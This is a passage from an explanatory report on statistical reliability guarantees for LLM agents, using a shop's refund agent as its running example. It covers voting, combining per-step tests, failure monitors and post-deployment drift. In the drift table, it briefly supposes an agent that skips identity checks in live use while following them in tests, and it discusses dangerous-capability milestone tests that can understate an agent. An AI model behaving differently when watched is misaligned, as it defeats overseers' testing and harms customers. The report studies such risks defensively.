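Without voting, an agent with 99% accuracy per step would have essentially no chance of finishing a million steps. Meyerson and colleagues report that relatively small models without extended reasoning were good enough. One flawless run shows only that the success rate is at least 5%, at 95% confidence. The error model implies a much higher rate, but only if its assumptions hold at every step.

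The assumption about p is the most fragile. If a common wrong answer lowered p to 40% at a single step, requiring a lead of 8 would select the correct answer less than 4% of the time, so the whole task would almost certainly fail. Meyerson and colleagues informally state the condition that, at each step, a correct answer must be likely and no wrong answer may be more likely.

Towers of Hanoi suits this approach unusually well. The task is already divided into steps, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how to find a good division automatically. The current position of the disks contains everything that matters about earlier moves. Answers are short enough for MAKER to compare them by exact match. An ordinary program can also solve the puzzle easily, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, but they chose it to test reliable execution.

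Only some of the refund agent's steps are similar. Computing a refund from a known price and rule has one right answer, so voting should work. Confirmation messages are almost never identical, so another model would have to judge which ones are equivalent. If the policy is ambiguous, most votes may reflect the same misreading, and if the order record is wrong, every vote will be wrong too.

### Actions that cannot be repeated

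In MAKER, a wrong vote changes the puzzle only if it wins. An agent that works on live accounts can change them on every attempt, before any vote. If the shop ran the refund agent five times on Ms Ortiz's request and then took a vote, it might already have paid her five times.

Repeating a task on a live system also violates the mathematical assumption that each run faces the same task. Suppose the agent correctly pays a $40 refund in the first run. In the second, it finds that refund and correctly refuses to pay again. Both runs are correct, but their votes differ, and a verifier that requires a payment would reject the second.

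The attempts therefore need to start from identical copies of the records and leave the real ones unchanged. For web tasks, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest running the attempts in a simulated environment, treating each as a plan, and letting the user choose which one to carry out. The simulation has to cover everything the agent can affect, because a test copy connected to the real payment service would still move money.

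A good plan can also fail when the agent carries it out. While the runs were in progress, the last hotel room may have been booked, or a colleague may have refunded the customer by hand. The guarantee covers success in the simulation, and it extends to the real task only if the simulation and the real system would behave alike.

The refund task is easy to split after its seventh step. The first seven steps read records and compute an amount, so the shop could run them five times with read-only access and vote on the amount and the receiving account together. The agent would then check again for an earlier refund, issue one payment, update the ticket and send the confirmation. Voting can't prevent mistakes in these last actions because they happen only once.

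## Testing steps separately and combining the results

The refund agent's first seven steps only read records and compute an amount, so the shop can test them as often as it likes. It can test the payment step only against a dummy account. Another team might buy one step from a supplier, or have no way to run all the parts together before launch. Such teams have test results for individual steps but need to make a claim about the whole task.

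### Adding and multiplying failure rates

Suppose a refund takes ten steps and is right whenever all ten are right. Every failed run then contains at least one wrong step, so the task's failure rate is at most the sum of the rates at which each step fails in full runs. This is the union bound, and it holds however the failures depend on each other. If no step fails in more than 0.5% of full runs, the task fails in at most 5%.

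The product rule multiplies success rates instead. If each of ten steps succeeds at least 99.5% of the time given that every earlier step succeeded, the task succeeds at least 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 95.1% of the time and fails at most 4.9%. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, points out that ordinary single-stage guarantees don't meet this condition, because they average over all runs, not only those that are correct so far. If each step fails in 0.5% of all runs and no run contains two failures, the task fails 5% of the time, slightly more than the product rule's 4.9% bound.

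At rates this low, the choice of rule hardly matters. A bigger problem for both rules is that a step may fail more often in a full run than in its own test. A test of the seventh step might start from a short, tidy record prepared by an engineer. In a full run, the agent works from the output of six earlier steps, and Sinha and colleagues found that a longer history lowered accuracy even when it was correct. If every step failed 1.5% of the time in full runs instead of 0.5%, the task could fail up to 15% of the time, even though all ten test results were accurate. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* raises the same concern about earlier context and adds that parts built on the same language model may fail together.

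### Three ways to support the same claim

Suppose the shop wants to claim with 95% confidence that the task fails at most 5% of the time. If every test succeeds, the shop needs to test 59 whole refunds, by the zero-failure rule.

With separate certificates, the shop gives each step a tenth of the 5%, or 0.5%. Each certificate could also be wrong, and the union bound applies to these errors too. If each has at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that any of the ten is wrong is at most 5%. Each step must therefore show a failure rate of at most 0.5% with 99.5% confidence, which takes

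ln(0.005)/ln(0.995) = 1,057.01,

or 1,058 clean tests. The ten steps need 10,580 tests in all. The product rule would allow each step a failure rate of 0.51%, which lowers the number only to 1,033 per step.

A joint argument uses all the tests against one claim. Let p₁ to p₁₀ be the steps' success probabilities, and suppose the shop tests each step n times in separate trials. The chance that every test succeeds is

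p₁ⁿ × p₂ⁿ × ... × p₁₀ⁿ = (p₁p₂...p₁₀)ⁿ.

If the product in brackets is the task's success rate, this is also the chance that n whole runs all succeed. The shop therefore needs 59 tests per step, or 590 in all, about as much work as 59 whole runs.

This argument assumes that each step succeeds as often in its test as it does in a full run after all earlier steps have succeeded. The claim still holds if the task succeeds more often than the product of the steps' success rates in testing, but not if it succeeds less often.

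With a slightly larger sample, the shop can use the union bound instead of the product. A step with failure rate q passes n tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nq). If the task fails more than 5% of the time, the ten step failure rates must add up to more than 5%, so the chance that every step passes all n of its tests is below e^(−0.05n), which is under 5% at n = 60. Step failures can now depend on one another in any way, as long as each step fails as often in testing as it does in full runs.

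| Method | Clean tests | Main assumption about the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole runs | 59 runs | None |
| Separate certificates | 1,058 per step | Each step fails no more often in full runs than in its test |
| Joint argument, product | 59 per step | The task succeeds at least as often as the product of the tested rates |
| Joint argument, union bound | 60 per step | Each step fails no more often in full runs than in its test |

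Separate certificates require so many tests because each step's own tests must rule out a 0.5% failure rate. In return, they bound every step's failure rate at 0.5%, whereas 60 clean tests of the payment step alone show only that it fails at most 4.9% of the time. But even a good agent will rarely earn all ten certificates. If every step failed 0.1% of the time, the agent would pass every test about 55% of the time with 59 tests per step, but only about once in 40,000 tries with 1,058 per step.

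The result with 60 tests is a special case of a method for software built from parts. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) applies the method to systems that engineers cannot test as a whole, for example because the subsystems are never all available at once. When any single failure makes the system fail, the 95% bound is ln(20) divided by the number of tests of the least-tested part. If the shop tested nine steps 1,000 times each and the payment step 60 times, the bound would still be 5%, because all the failures might be in the payment step.

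### Calibrating on the worst step of each run

A team that has every step's score from the same runs doesn't have to split its allowed error rate among the steps. KnowNo ranked each robot plan by the correct step in which the model had the least confidence. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies the same idea to pipelines, in which each stage passes its output to the next. A step scores high when the model assigned the correct output a low probability, and *PASC* sets the threshold using only the highest score from each run. As with KnowNo, the guarantee covers the whole run if runs are exchangeable.

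For a 95% target with 300 runs, the shop would take the 286th smallest of these highest scores. If it instead calibrated ten steps separately at 99.5% each, it would have to take the largest score seen at every step. It would also need at least 199 runs to set the thresholds, compared with 19 for the joint method.

The scores from different steps have to share a scale, because one difficult step can raise the threshold and lengthen the shortlists at all the other steps. The threshold can also change the runs. If the agent asks for help more often under the new rule, later steps start from different states than they did during calibration. Lin and colleagues note that, unlike in most uses of conformal prediction, an agent's own actions cause such shifts.

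Kotte tested a pipeline that finds names in news text, links them to entries in a knowledge base and classifies them. With a target of 90%, the joint method covered all three stages in 96.4% of cases, compared with 93.4% when the allowed error was divided equally among the stages and 86.5% when each stage was calibrated separately at 90%. With a target of 80%, the joint method reached only 76.6%. These results are weak evidence that the method produces correct outputs, because Kotte's scores measure the model's confidence in its top predictions without using the true labels. "Coverage" therefore counts how often that confidence cleared the threshold. Kotte also did not test an agent.

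### Overlapping failures in a two-stage pipeline

Joint calibration is impossible when suppliers report only whether their stage passed or failed. Li studied this situation with a security system that first sorts network traffic into five categories and then identifies which of four variants of an attack it is. Each stage returned a conformal shortlist with a target error of 5%, so the union bound on the pipeline's error was 10%. Across six open models and two datasets, the true answer was missing from at least one shortlist 7.3% of the time on average. In nearly all of these misses, the shortlist was empty, and a system could pass such cases to a person.

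The pipeline did better than 10% partly because some inputs failed at both stages. For two stages with failure rates p₁ and p₂,

pipeline failure rate = p₁ + p₂ − q,

where q is the share of runs in which both fail. Subtracting q avoids counting those runs twice. A team that could measure q would have a tighter bound.

But two steps' failures can overlap simply because of how the steps are labeled. In Li's original design, the second stage's label was another name for the first stage's category, and the two stages' failures had an average correlation of 0.78. After Li gave the second stage a real task, the average fell to 0.30, with correlations close to zero on one dataset and from 0.15 to 0.78 on the other. The shop could make the same mistake by grading "found the right order" and "checked the right purchase date" as two steps, since the wrong order usually has the wrong date.

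Li also tested whether the remaining overlap in failures came from using the same model for both stages. On the dataset where failures were correlated, the correlation was 0.51 whether one model handled both stages or different models did. It disappeared when Li shuffled the inputs so that the two stages no longer handled the same ones. Some inputs in this pipeline were therefore hard for every model, and buying each step from a different supplier would not have made the failures independent.

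### Why pairs are not enough for three stages

With three or more stages, even perfect knowledge of every pair leaves the task's failure rate open. Li constructs two pipelines in which each stage fails in 50% of runs and each pair of stages fails together in 27%:

| Stages that fail in a run | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 4% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 69% |
| Exactly two | 69% | 0% |
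| All three | 4% | 27% |
| At least one | 73% | 96% |

Failures are spread evenly over the stages, so comparing stages two at a time can't distinguish the pipelines. A pipeline with independent stages would fail 87.5% of the time, which is between the two pipelines' failure rates. A pipeline can therefore fail more often than one with independent stages even if failures are positively correlated between every two stages.

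Adding the stage failure rates and subtracting the rate at which each pair of stages fails together gives a lower limit on the pipeline's failure rate, but the team needs an upper limit. For example, if three stages always fail together, in 5% of runs, the formula gives 15% − 15% = 0, although the pipeline fails 5% of the time.

A valid bound subtracts only enough overlaps to link the stages in a chain or tree, such as those between stages 1 and 2 and between stages 2 and 3. Each stage after the first then adds only the runs in which it fails and the stage linked to it does not. For the three stages that fail together, the bound is 15% − 10% = 5%, which is exact. For both pipelines in the table, it is 150% − 54% = 96%. This is exact for B and far too high for A, but no better bound is possible from the overlaps between pairs of stages alone.

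### How much the correlation was worth

A team has to observe an overlap before it can certify it. If two stages fail together in 0.1% of runs, a team needs about 3,000 full runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Li's first audit used about 400 runs per model on one dataset and 109 on the other. Its average upper bound was 12.4%, worse than the 10% that the union bound gave without any audit.

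With 3,500 and 1,376 runs, the average bound fell to 8.6%, an improvement of 13.7% over the union bound. Li counted the runs in which either stage failed and computed an exact binomial bound, which required access to both stages on the same runs. The gain therefore came from testing the whole pipeline. The modular method, which combines separate bounds on the two stages and their overlap, improved on the 10% union bound by only 0.6%, because each of its three estimates adds uncertainty.

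Even the direct audit put the bound below 10% for only seven of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. This comparison slightly disadvantages the audits, because their bounds hold with 95% confidence for the particular calibrated pipelines, while the 10% is an average over possible calibrations. Still, a team that can observe full runs should usually bound the task's failure rate directly. Li tested only two stages, and the modular method would require estimating more quantities for a task with ten.

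### Milestone tests of dangerous tasks

Developers also test steps separately to show that an agent is unlikely to complete a dangerous task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* reanalyses one such record, which has ten failures at each of four milestones. It examines how many attempts an agent could make while its chance of completing the task stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. Each attempt is one try at one milestone.

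If all four milestones have the same success probability p, the forty failures rule out values of p above 8.8%, because the chance of forty failures, (1 − p)⁴⁰, would then be below 2.5%. Unequal probabilities that make the forty failures equally likely have a smaller product, so the upper limit for one uninterrupted pass is 0.088⁴, the 1 in 16,600 already given.

The number of attempts this allows depends on how much progress a failure erases. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it must succeed four times in a row. In B attempts, such a streak can end on any of B − 3 attempts, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3)p⁴, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this limit to 185 attempts.

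If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, in any of its attempts. The chance is then about 0.8% with ten attempts and above 1% with eleven. The paper's formula also covers partial progress, such as a save point after the second milestone:

| What a failure erases | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|
| All progress | 169 |
| Progress since a save point halfway | 20 |
| Nothing | 10 |

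Confusing the two rules could be a serious mistake. If p is 8.8%, an agent that keeps its progress would complete the task within 169 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. Testing each milestone with twenty failures instead of ten would raise the limit to 2,427 attempts if failures erase everything, but only to 19 if they erase nothing. An agent that saves files and notes as it works is closer to the second case, so a developer who uses the larger number should be able to show that failure erases the agent's progress.

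### Starting from prepared states

These limits rest on the untested assumption that, whatever happened earlier, an agent in deployment never has a better chance of passing a milestone than it had from the prepared state. An agent that reached the third milestone by itself might have found a password on the way that was missing from the prepared state. It might also learn from its failures, or find a route that skips a milestone, which the model rules out.

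Limiting each milestone's average success rate across deployments is not enough to justify multiplying the limits. Suppose a lucky circumstance, such as an unlocked administrator account, makes every attempt succeed in 5% of deployments, and every attempt fails in the other 95%. Tests of each milestone in fresh deployments would succeed 5% of the time. Multiplying the rates for four milestones gives 1 in 160,000, but the agent completes the whole task in 1 deployment out of 20. If milestones can depend on one another in any way, the forty failures justify no tighter limit than forty failed runs of the whole task would, which is an upper limit of 8.8% on the chance of success in one pass.

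### Limiting success and guaranteeing it

Combining the results of separate tests supports much stronger claims that an agent will fail than that it will succeed. The limit of 1 in 16,600 is so low because the agent must succeed at all four steps and is unlikely to succeed at any one of them. If an agent instead succeeded in all forty tests, the joint argument would show only that it completes the task at least 69% of the time. Completing the task requires every step to succeed, so each additional step is another chance to fail.

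When steps tend to succeed in the same runs, an agent completes the whole task more often than the product of its step success rates suggests. Using the product is therefore safe for claiming that an agent completes refunds reliably, but it can understate the risk that an agent completes a dangerous task. Li proves the general result for a strong form of positive dependence, which positive correlation between every pair of steps does not guarantee.

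If the prepared starting states are easier than those in real runs, a refund test can make the agent look more reliable than it is. In a test of a dangerous task, the concern is starting states that are harder than real ones, because they can make the agent look less capable than it is. The shop can reduce this error by starting its tests from states saved during real refunds whose earlier steps were correct. A developer testing for danger may have no such states for the later milestones, because the agent has never reached them unaided.

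## Stopping a run that is likely to fail

If a monitor could detect a failing refund before the agent issues the payment at the eighth step, the shop could stop the run and pass the request to a person. Most research on early stopping aims to reduce computing costs instead. That matters less to the shop because only 4% of its runs fail, so even a perfect monitor would cut those costs by only about 4%.

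A monitor consists of a verifier that scores the run after every step and a rule for when those scores trigger an alarm. Its false alarm rate is the share of runs it flags among those that would have succeeded.

### Repeated checks multiply false alarms

Suppose the shop flags a run as soon as its score falls below a fixed threshold, and that at any one step 5% of the runs that will succeed score below it. Each run is checked ten times. If the same runs score low every time, the false alarm rate is 5%. If low scores are independent across steps, it is 40%, and if each low score occurs in a different run, it is 50%. For the 288 successful runs in the shop's test, the rule would raise about 14, 116 or 144 false alarms to catch at most 12 failures.

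The shop could divide its allowed false alarms among the ten checks. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is valid but stricter than necessary when the same runs tend to fail several checks.

Accurate probabilities don't solve the problem either. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) imagine a verifier that correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. Each group contains about half of the successes, so a rule that flags runs with less than a 1% chance of success would flag about half of the successful runs rather than 1% of them.

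### How e-valuator sets its threshold

Sadhuka and colleagues released a method called e-valuator in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. It works with any verifier, because it uses only the scores:

1. The verifier scores each calibration run after every step, and a grader determines which runs succeeded.
2. The team splits the runs at random into two halves. On the first half, it trains a classifier for each step that estimates the chance of failure from all the scores so far.
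3. The team converts each estimate into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely those scores are in a failing run than in a succeeding one.
4. For each successful run in the second half, the team records the highest ratio that the run reached at any step.
5. The team ranks these maxima and uses one of them as the threshold.

The conversion in the third step follows from Bayes' rule:

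likelihood ratio = (odds of failure given the scores)/(odds of failure before any scores).

The shop's agent fails 4% of the time, so the odds of failure start at 1 to 24. If the classifier gives a 20% chance of failure after the fifth step, the odds are now 1 to 4, and the ratio of the new odds to the starting odds is 6.

Taking the maximum solves the problem of repeated checks. A run triggers an alarm at some step exactly when its highest ratio is above the threshold, so a bound on the maximum covers all ten checks, however the scores depend on one another. KnowNo ranked robot plans by their least certain correct step for the same reason. The shop wants its alarms before the payment, so it could take the maximum over only the first seven steps. The threshold would then be the same or lower.

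The threshold depends on α, the allowed false alarm rate, and δ, the chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to a higher rate. Suppose the shop's second half contains 144 successful runs, and the shop chooses α = 9% and δ = 1%. If 9% of all successful runs exceeded some threshold, the chance that five or fewer of the 144 did so would be 0.9%, and the chance that six or fewer did would be 2.2%. The shop therefore uses the 139th smallest maximum, which leaves five above it. With 99% confidence, at most 9% of future successful runs will trigger an alarm. Averaged over calibration sets, the false alarm rate is at most 10%, which is the 9% plus the 1% chance of a bad calibration set.

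The strictest threshold available is the largest maximum, which no calibration run exceeds. By the same calculation as the zero-failure rule, this threshold is high enough only if the second half contains at least ln(δ)/ln(1 − α) successful runs. With fewer, e-valuator never raises an alarm. For α = 9% and δ = 1%, the formula gives 48.8, so the shop needs at least 49 successful runs. If the average target is again split nine to one between α and δ, a target of 5% requires 116 successful runs and a target of 1% requires 765.

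The guarantee holds even if the classifiers are poor, but then the monitor catches few failures. The first half of the shop's runs would contain only about six failures, too few to train ten classifiers well. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred calibration runs were enough in their experiments, but their agents failed more often, with 43% of answers wrong on one dataset.

### Why an estimated ratio needs calibration

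If the shop knew the exact likelihood ratio, it could set a threshold without any calibration runs. Suppose that, given the scores so far, the next score is low in 10% of succeeding runs and 40% of failing ones. A low score then multiplies the ratio by 0.4/0.1, and a high score multiplies it by 0.6/0.9. In a run that will succeed, the expected multiplier is

0.1 × (0.4/0.1) + 0.9 × (0.6/0.9) = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.

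The ratio therefore behaves like the stake in a fair bet, as in the confidence sequences for test results. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true, and here the hypothesis is that the run will succeed. A test martingale is a sequence of e-values that starts at 1 and whose expected next value, under this hypothesis, always equals its current value.

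Ville's inequality therefore applies, as it did for confidence sequences, so the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1/α in a successful run is at most α. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) describes Ville's inequality as an extension of Markov's inequality, which covers only one fixed check. If the shop stops a run when the ratio reaches 10, it will stop at most 10% of successful runs, however many steps they take. Among all valid tests of this kind, the exact ratio has the fastest average growth in failing runs, measured on a logarithmic scale.

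When the initial odds of failure are 1 to 24, a ratio of 10 raises the chance of failure from 4% to only 29%, so the run will still probably succeed.

In practice, a classifier estimates the ratio, and small errors can compound. If the estimated ratio grows by an average factor of 1.05 instead of 1 at each step of a successful run, the bound after ten steps is 16% instead of 10%. When Sadhuka and colleagues tested a variant of the 1/α rule with estimated ratios, it exceeded its false alarm limit on four of six datasets. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) also found that the uncalibrated version of e-valuator exceeded its limit on one of two models, at targets of 5% and 10%. Calibrating on the maxima avoids this problem because it does not require the ratio to be accurate.

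### Results on questions and mathematics

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three agents. The language model Claude Haiku 3.5 scored the runs of Aviary and OctoTools, which call tools. A model trained to judge single reasoning steps scored the work of Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. They calibrated E-valuator on a fifth of each dataset, tested it on the rest, and repeated this over 50 random splits. Its average false alarm rate stayed within the target on all six datasets.

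HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from more than one article. With a false alarm target of 40%, the results were:

| Rule | Failing runs caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier, flag below a 40% chance of success | 84% | 60% |
| Variant of the 1/α rule with estimated ratios | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Calibrated threshold on the verifier's scores | 36% | 12% |

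E-valuator caught more failures than any other rule that met the target. But the comparison with the calibrated threshold is not quite fair, because that rule raised less than a third of the false alarms it was allowed and might have caught more failures at a false-alarm rate of 31%.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, stopping early reduced the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) that the agent generated by 16%, but it also reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%. The agent therefore gave 14% fewer correct answers and used only about 2% fewer tokens per correct answer, not counting the verifier's computation. Other rules saved less than 2% of the tokens at comparable accuracy.

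Three of the datasets contain mathematics problems and three contain factual or exam questions. None involves changing a customer's records, so the results are weak evidence about agents like the shop's.

Schirmer and colleagues found that a single calibrated threshold on the verifier's scores caught nearly as many wrong solutions to MATH problems as e-valuator did, and flagged them earlier, typically about halfway through. But they measured speed only on the failures each monitor caught. A monitor that also catches failures with late warning signs will look slower, even if it catches the others just as early.

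The quality of the verifier had a large effect. With Mistral-7B and a false alarm target of about 30%, monitors caught more than 90% of wrong solutions when they used a specially trained verifier, but only about half when they used the probabilities that Mistral gave to its own words.

Good verifiers for customer service may be hard to find. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether model judges could spot runs in which an agent claims success but the records show failure. On τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, no judge had an AUROC above 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies reached 0.83.

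### How many unflagged runs are still wrong

A bound on false alarms does not limit the errors that customers receive. Suppose that 60% of runs would succeed. This figure is an assumption, not a result from the HotpotQA experiment. At e-valuator's measured rates, 100 runs would divide as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 18.6 | 41.4 |
| Would fail | 31.2 | 8.8 |

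Of the 50.2 unflagged runs, 8.8 are wrong, or about 17.5%, which is much better than the 40% without a monitor. The false alarm target of 40% isn't enough to predict this improvement, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would also meet that target.

At the refund agent's 96% success rate, about 1.3% of the refunds that the same monitor left unflagged would be wrong. The monitor would flag about 33 of every 100 runs, and 30 of those would have succeeded. To limit wrong refunds, the shop could calibrate its rule on accepted errors or test the agent and monitor as one system.

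The calibration runs need to continue to the end with the alarm switched off, because if the monitor stopped a run, the shop would not learn whether it would have succeeded. For refunds, this means doing the runs in a test environment or holding the final payments for review.

### Bounding missed failures instead

Sadhuka and colleagues note that a team can reverse the test to limit the share of failing runs it misses. The team tests the hypothesis "this run will fail", inverts the ratio, and calibrates on failing runs. A high ratio is now evidence of success, so the monitor clears a run when its ratio exceeds the threshold. At most the chosen share of failing runs will ever be cleared.

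The reversed test no longer limits false alarms, and with a weak verifier it may clear very few good runs. It also cannot reject a run early, because a run that has not been cleared might still be cleared at a later step. The shop could send any request not cleared by the seventh step to a person before payment.

The larger drawback for the shop is the amount of data it needs. Setting the threshold for a 9% limit at 99% confidence takes 49 failing runs. At a 4% failure rate, the shop would need about 1,225 runs to collect them, plus additional runs to train the classifiers. The original test needs 49 successful runs, which the shop could collect in about 51 runs.

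Schirmer and colleagues also describe a limit on missed failures for their simpler monitor, which keeps the early alarms. The shop would find the lowest score in each failing calibration run and set the threshold high enough that nearly all of those scores fall below it. This method also needs failing calibration runs, and a higher threshold causes more false alarms.

### Predicting failure from inside the model

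In the first few steps, an agent's behavior may reveal little about whether the run will fail, so Ruan and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of the agent's language model. They tested three small models on TextCraft, a crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated online store. On TextCraft, a probe for the model Qwen-2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round of interaction.

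Their system can stop a run after any of the first six rounds. It tries 46,656 ways of dividing the allowed losses among the six checks and picks the one that saves the most tokens on separate validation runs. With a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, it saved 60.2% of tokens in the best case on TextCraft, compared with 40.1% for the best single check. In the best case on WebShop, it saved 54.9%, compared with 8.3% for the best single check. Tokens used per successful run fell by more than half in the TextCraft case, compared with about 2% for e-valuator on MATH.

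The stopping rule behind these savings has been tested empirically but has no formal guarantee. In every setting, the average share of successful runs it kept was within 2.4 percentage points of the target. To get a guarantee, Ruan and colleagues would freeze the rule and test it on new successful runs. By the zero-failure rule, it would have to stop none of 149 such runs to certify, with 95% confidence, that it keeps at least 98% of successful runs.

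Users of a closed model usually can't read its activations. When Ruan and colleagues restricted the monitor to a few simple features of behavior, such as error messages and output length, savings on WebShop fell from 41.6% to 9.9% for one model at a 95% target. More elaborate monitors might do better. The monitor in *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learned warning signs from messages, tool calls and feedback, and it predicted failure better than the strongest baseline in all 24 settings tested. However, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that the PrefixGuard results also show a monitor can rank runs well without giving useful first alerts at a low false alarm rate.

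A failed run can go well for many steps before its fatal mistake. If the training data labels every step of that run "failed", the monitor learns to treat the good early steps as warning signs. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) instead splits each failed run at the first serious error that the agent never corrects.

### Agents become overconfident late in a run

The easiest signal to obtain is the agent's own estimate, at each step, of the chance that the whole task will succeed. Lin and colleagues compared these estimates with the success rate among runs that reached the same step. The table shows the estimate minus the success rate, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

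| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30.1 | +83.2 |

Overconfidence grew in all four cases, although the late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 observations. One reason is that easy tasks finish early, so the runs that continue are increasingly likely to fail, and the agents did not lower their estimates enough to match. In the first case, 77% of runs that finished in three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit.

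A fixed threshold on the agent's confidence could therefore fail to trigger in the late steps, when failure is most likely. On ALFWorld, the step count predicted failure better than the agent's own estimate. For Qwen, the AUROC was 0.755 for the step count and 0.533 for the agent's estimate. For Llama, the figures were 0.768 and 0.293, which means that Llama tended to be more confident in the runs that failed. On HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues found that the step count was almost useless for predicting failure in Gemini's runs, and that Gemini's own estimates were better.

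Adjusting the estimates for all steps together does not fix the drift. When Lin and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-32B, the average error became very small, but the overconfidence at late steps barely changed. A method that trains a separate classifier for each step, such as e-valuator, can learn that a run still going at step 40 usually fails.

Warnings may also come too late to help. On ALFWorld, the first wrong step came on average 35% of the way through a run for Qwen and 20% for Llama. At that step, both agents' confidence in their chosen action was about 85%.

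### Training an agent to predict its own failure

In October 2026, Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to improve these estimates by training. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, stated its confidence c at every step and received a reward of

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. The expected reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating.

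On recorded runs from three environments, training raised the AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a predictor that used only the step number and output length did as well or better in two of the three. Hathidara therefore also trained the agent on live ALFWorld tasks and looked at its first three steps, where the step number gives almost no information. The AUROC there rose from 0.69 to 0.74–0.79, depending on the reward used.

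The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Much of this improvement came from lowering the agent's overall confidence to reflect how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful runs.

Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. On ALFWorld, training did not measurably improve the agent's ability to tell them apart, and the gain came from recognizing hard tasks sooner. On TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the agent got better at telling them apart in the first few steps, but the improvement disappeared over the full run. Each version of the live training used one random seed, and few tasks had both successes and failures to compare, so Hathidara could have missed small effects.

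The difference affects what the shop should do after an alarm. If the agent can only recognize hard requests, a second attempt is likely to fail too, and the shop should pass the request to a person. Retrying makes sense when the alarm detects a bad attempt at a request the agent can usually handle.

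## Keeping a guarantee valid after deployment

The shop's claim covers version 3.2 of its agent and requests like last month's, and both can change after launch. In the foreign-currency example, all the failures came from the 8% of requests that involved a foreign currency. If the shop starts selling in Japan and these requests rise to 16%, the failure rate doubles from 4% to 8%, which is above the 6.5% in the shop's claim, even though the agent hasn't changed. The claim is still true of last month's requests but not of the current ones.

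### What can break a certificate

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that drift can start in users' requests, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback, or the policy on what to refuse. Five changes matter most for the shop.

| Change | Example | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of request | Customers begin to ask for refunds on gift cards | The mix of requests, before anyone knows the outcomes |
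| A model or tool update | The payment service starts reporting amounts in cents | Old requests give different results when the shop reruns them |
| Users who adapt | Customers learn that claims under $50 rarely go to a person | Claims pile up just below $50, and audits find errors in high-scoring runs |
| An agent that behaves differently when tested | The agent verifies identities in tests but skips the check in live use | Live audits find more failures than the test did on similar requests |
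| An accept rule that changes which cases arrive next | Customers whose requests go to a person submit them again | The share of repeat requests rises |

Repeated requests can invalidate a calibrated guarantee. If a shop's rule accepts a wrong result 10% of the time and a customer submits the same bad request five times, there is a 41% chance that at least one gets through, assuming the attempts are independent. The calibration set contained each request only once, so the measured error rate didn't account for resubmissions. The shop could avoid the problem by treating all requests about one order as a single case.

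More testing can't fix a difference between test behavior and live behavior. If every test customer has an order number that starts with "TEST", 30,000 error-free runs show only how the agent handles those orders. Making the test environment more realistic helps, but live runs are better evidence. If the shop waits until live runs finish to choose which ones to audit, the agent can't behave differently on the audited ones.

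### Disturbing the agent on purpose

The shop can test how its agent handles some changes before they happen. Rabanser and colleagues reran their two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA, under three kinds of disturbance. They divided each model's accuracy under disturbance by its undisturbed accuracy, capping the ratio at 1.

- **Faults:** tool calls failed at random with timeouts, server errors and similar problems.
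- **Environment:** the data kept their meaning but changed format. For example, `flight_number` became `flightNumber`, and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.
- **Wording:** GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and format changes. Changes in wording mattered more, and their effect varied widely between models. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that customer-service tools allow only a few sensible actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on an open web task it can lead the agent to take a completely different series of steps.

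The fault test injected faults into 20% of calls, but going by the published pseudocode, the agent would see a fault on only about 2% of calls. The software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their format changes leave out larger disruptions, such as a new version of a tool's interface or a reorganized database.

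The wording result matters most for companies that tested their agent on requests written by their own engineers, because a sample of real requests already includes customers' typos in the right proportion.

### Shortlists that always miss

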